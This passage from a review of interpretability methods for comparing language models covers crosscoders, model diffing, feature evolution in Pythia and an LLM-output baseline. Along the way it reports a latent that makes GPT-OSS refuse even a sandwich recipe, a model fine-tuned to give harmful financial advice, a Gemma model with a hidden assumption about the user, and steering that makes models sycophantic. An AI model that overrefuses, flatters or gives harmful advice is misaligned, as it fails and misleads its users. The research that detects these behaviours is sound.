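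Earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political differences, but they had not expected to find a latent that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. It was specific to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that they compared with a DeepSeek model. Strengthening the latent made GPT-OSS refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Weakening it removed the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work.

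These examples are the best of a large set, and most of the exclusive latents captured no meaningful difference in behaviour. Across five training runs with different seeds or group sizes, the Communist Party latent appeared every time, the American one four times, and the narrower latents about Chinese politics two or three times each. In preliminary tests, the method also had trouble comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, and near-copies of the same latent appeared in both exclusive groups.

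A model may still have a concept even if the latent for it is exclusive to the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's direction, not that Llama is unaware of the Communist Party's positions.

### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of several alternative MLP blocks, called experts, whereas a dense model sends every token through the same block. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, 2026) trained a five-layer model of each kind, with the same number of weights used per token, on about a billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories in the style of children's books. A BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared latents explained about 87% of the variance in the two models' third-layer activations.

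| Group | Relative norm | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to the mixture model | 0–0.3 | 910 |
| Shared | 0.3–0.7 | 18,940 |
| Specific to the dense model | 0.7–1 | 3,226 |

The relative norms didn't form the three clear groups found for Claude and its base model. The counts therefore depend heavily on where the boundaries are, and these are much wider than the 0.9 cutoff in the Gemma experiments. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture model learned fewer unique features, but they compared only one model of each kind, so the difference could also come from the seeds. They also did not examine what the latents responded to.

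They also found that many "shared" latents had unrelated directions in the two models, and that some had opposite directions. They took this as a sign that a standard crosscoder overestimates what the models share. This inference is doubtful because two models trained from scratch can represent the same feature along unrelated directions, as McCann found for Pythia models with different seeds. The designated shared latents had matching directions only because the design forces them to match.

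The method was also hard to tune. The recommended penalty of 10–20% for designated latents gave poor reconstructions, and Chaudhari and colleagues needed about 70%. They attribute this to the greater difference between separately trained models, but requiring the same direction in both models may also contribute.

### Following features through training

A crosscoder can be trained on many models, with a decoder for each. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained one on 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M and another on 32 of Pythia-6.9B, with both sets running from the random initial weights to the end of training. They took the length of a latent's direction in each snapshot as a measure of how strongly the feature is present at that point, and checked this interpretation with linear probes.

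Some features existed in the random initial network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, about when Trott found previous-token heads appearing in Pythia models. Feature directions from before that point were nearly at right angles to those from after it. Later the directions rotated more slowly, and most features, once formed, lasted for over 60% of the snapshots.

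In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order makes sense because induction uses information about previous tokens. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues also removed latents and measured the effect on three tasks, including indirect-object identification. A few tens of latents were enough to disrupt or recover performance across snapshots, so the method can identify features the model uses, not just features that are present.

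Thasarathan and colleagues' universal sparse autoencoders also learn one dictionary for several models, in their case vision models. The main difference is that a crosscoder's encoder takes all the models' activations as input together, whereas a universal sparse autoencoder encodes one model's activations at a time and has to rebuild every model's activations from that code. The universal sparse autoencoder is a stricter test of shared information, because each model's activations alone must be enough to identify the latent. It is less suited to finding differences, since a feature that only one model has can't help to rebuild the other models' activations.

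### Comparison with a simpler baseline

Reading two models' answers may be enough to find out how their behaviour differs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding differences between two models' answers to the same 1,000 user prompts. In the first, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group. In the second, a separate "reader" model with a sparse autoencoder processed the answers, and the researchers looked for latents that were active more often on one model's text.

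On 500 new prompts, the differences that the two methods reported were about equally accurate, common and interesting, but the language model gave broader descriptions. For two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model reported that one used more tables, while the autoencoder method reported more of the characters that make up a table. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language model reported that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

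The experiment did not include crosscoders, which read the compared models' own activations. But it sets a standard for them, because a difference that is obvious from the models' answers doesn't justify training one. The case for examining activations is strongest when a difference rarely shows in the output. Kempf and colleagues tested one such model, a version of Gemma trained to assume that the user is female. The model almost never expressed this assumption on the experiment's prompts, and neither method detected it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it.

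### What a shared latent establishes

A shared latent shows that the two layers contain information that occurs together in the training data, but not that the information is the same. If one network's layer encodes a digit's background colour, the other's encodes its shape, and the two cues always agree, a single latent can point along the colour direction in the first network and the shape direction in the second. This latent can have a relative norm of 0.5 and reconstruct both layers perfectly. Only images on which the cues conflict would show that one layer encodes colour and the other shape.

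A shared latent also doesn't show that the networks use the information in the same way. The two networks in the first section have identical hidden layers but different causal structures, and a crosscoder could describe those layers entirely with shared latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues similarly caution that a latent specific to one model may reflect a superficial difference in representation rather than in how the models process information.

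Intervening in both models helps with this problem. Without using the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction that makes Llama sycophantic. They then picked the shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to it and averaged those latents' Qwen directions, giving closer matches more weight. Steering Qwen along the result made it sycophantic in much the same way. This is better evidence of a shared role than the relative norm, because Qwen's later layers had to respond to the direction. Testing whether Qwen also relies on that direction when it flatters users without being steered would require removing the direction and checking whether the flattery stops.
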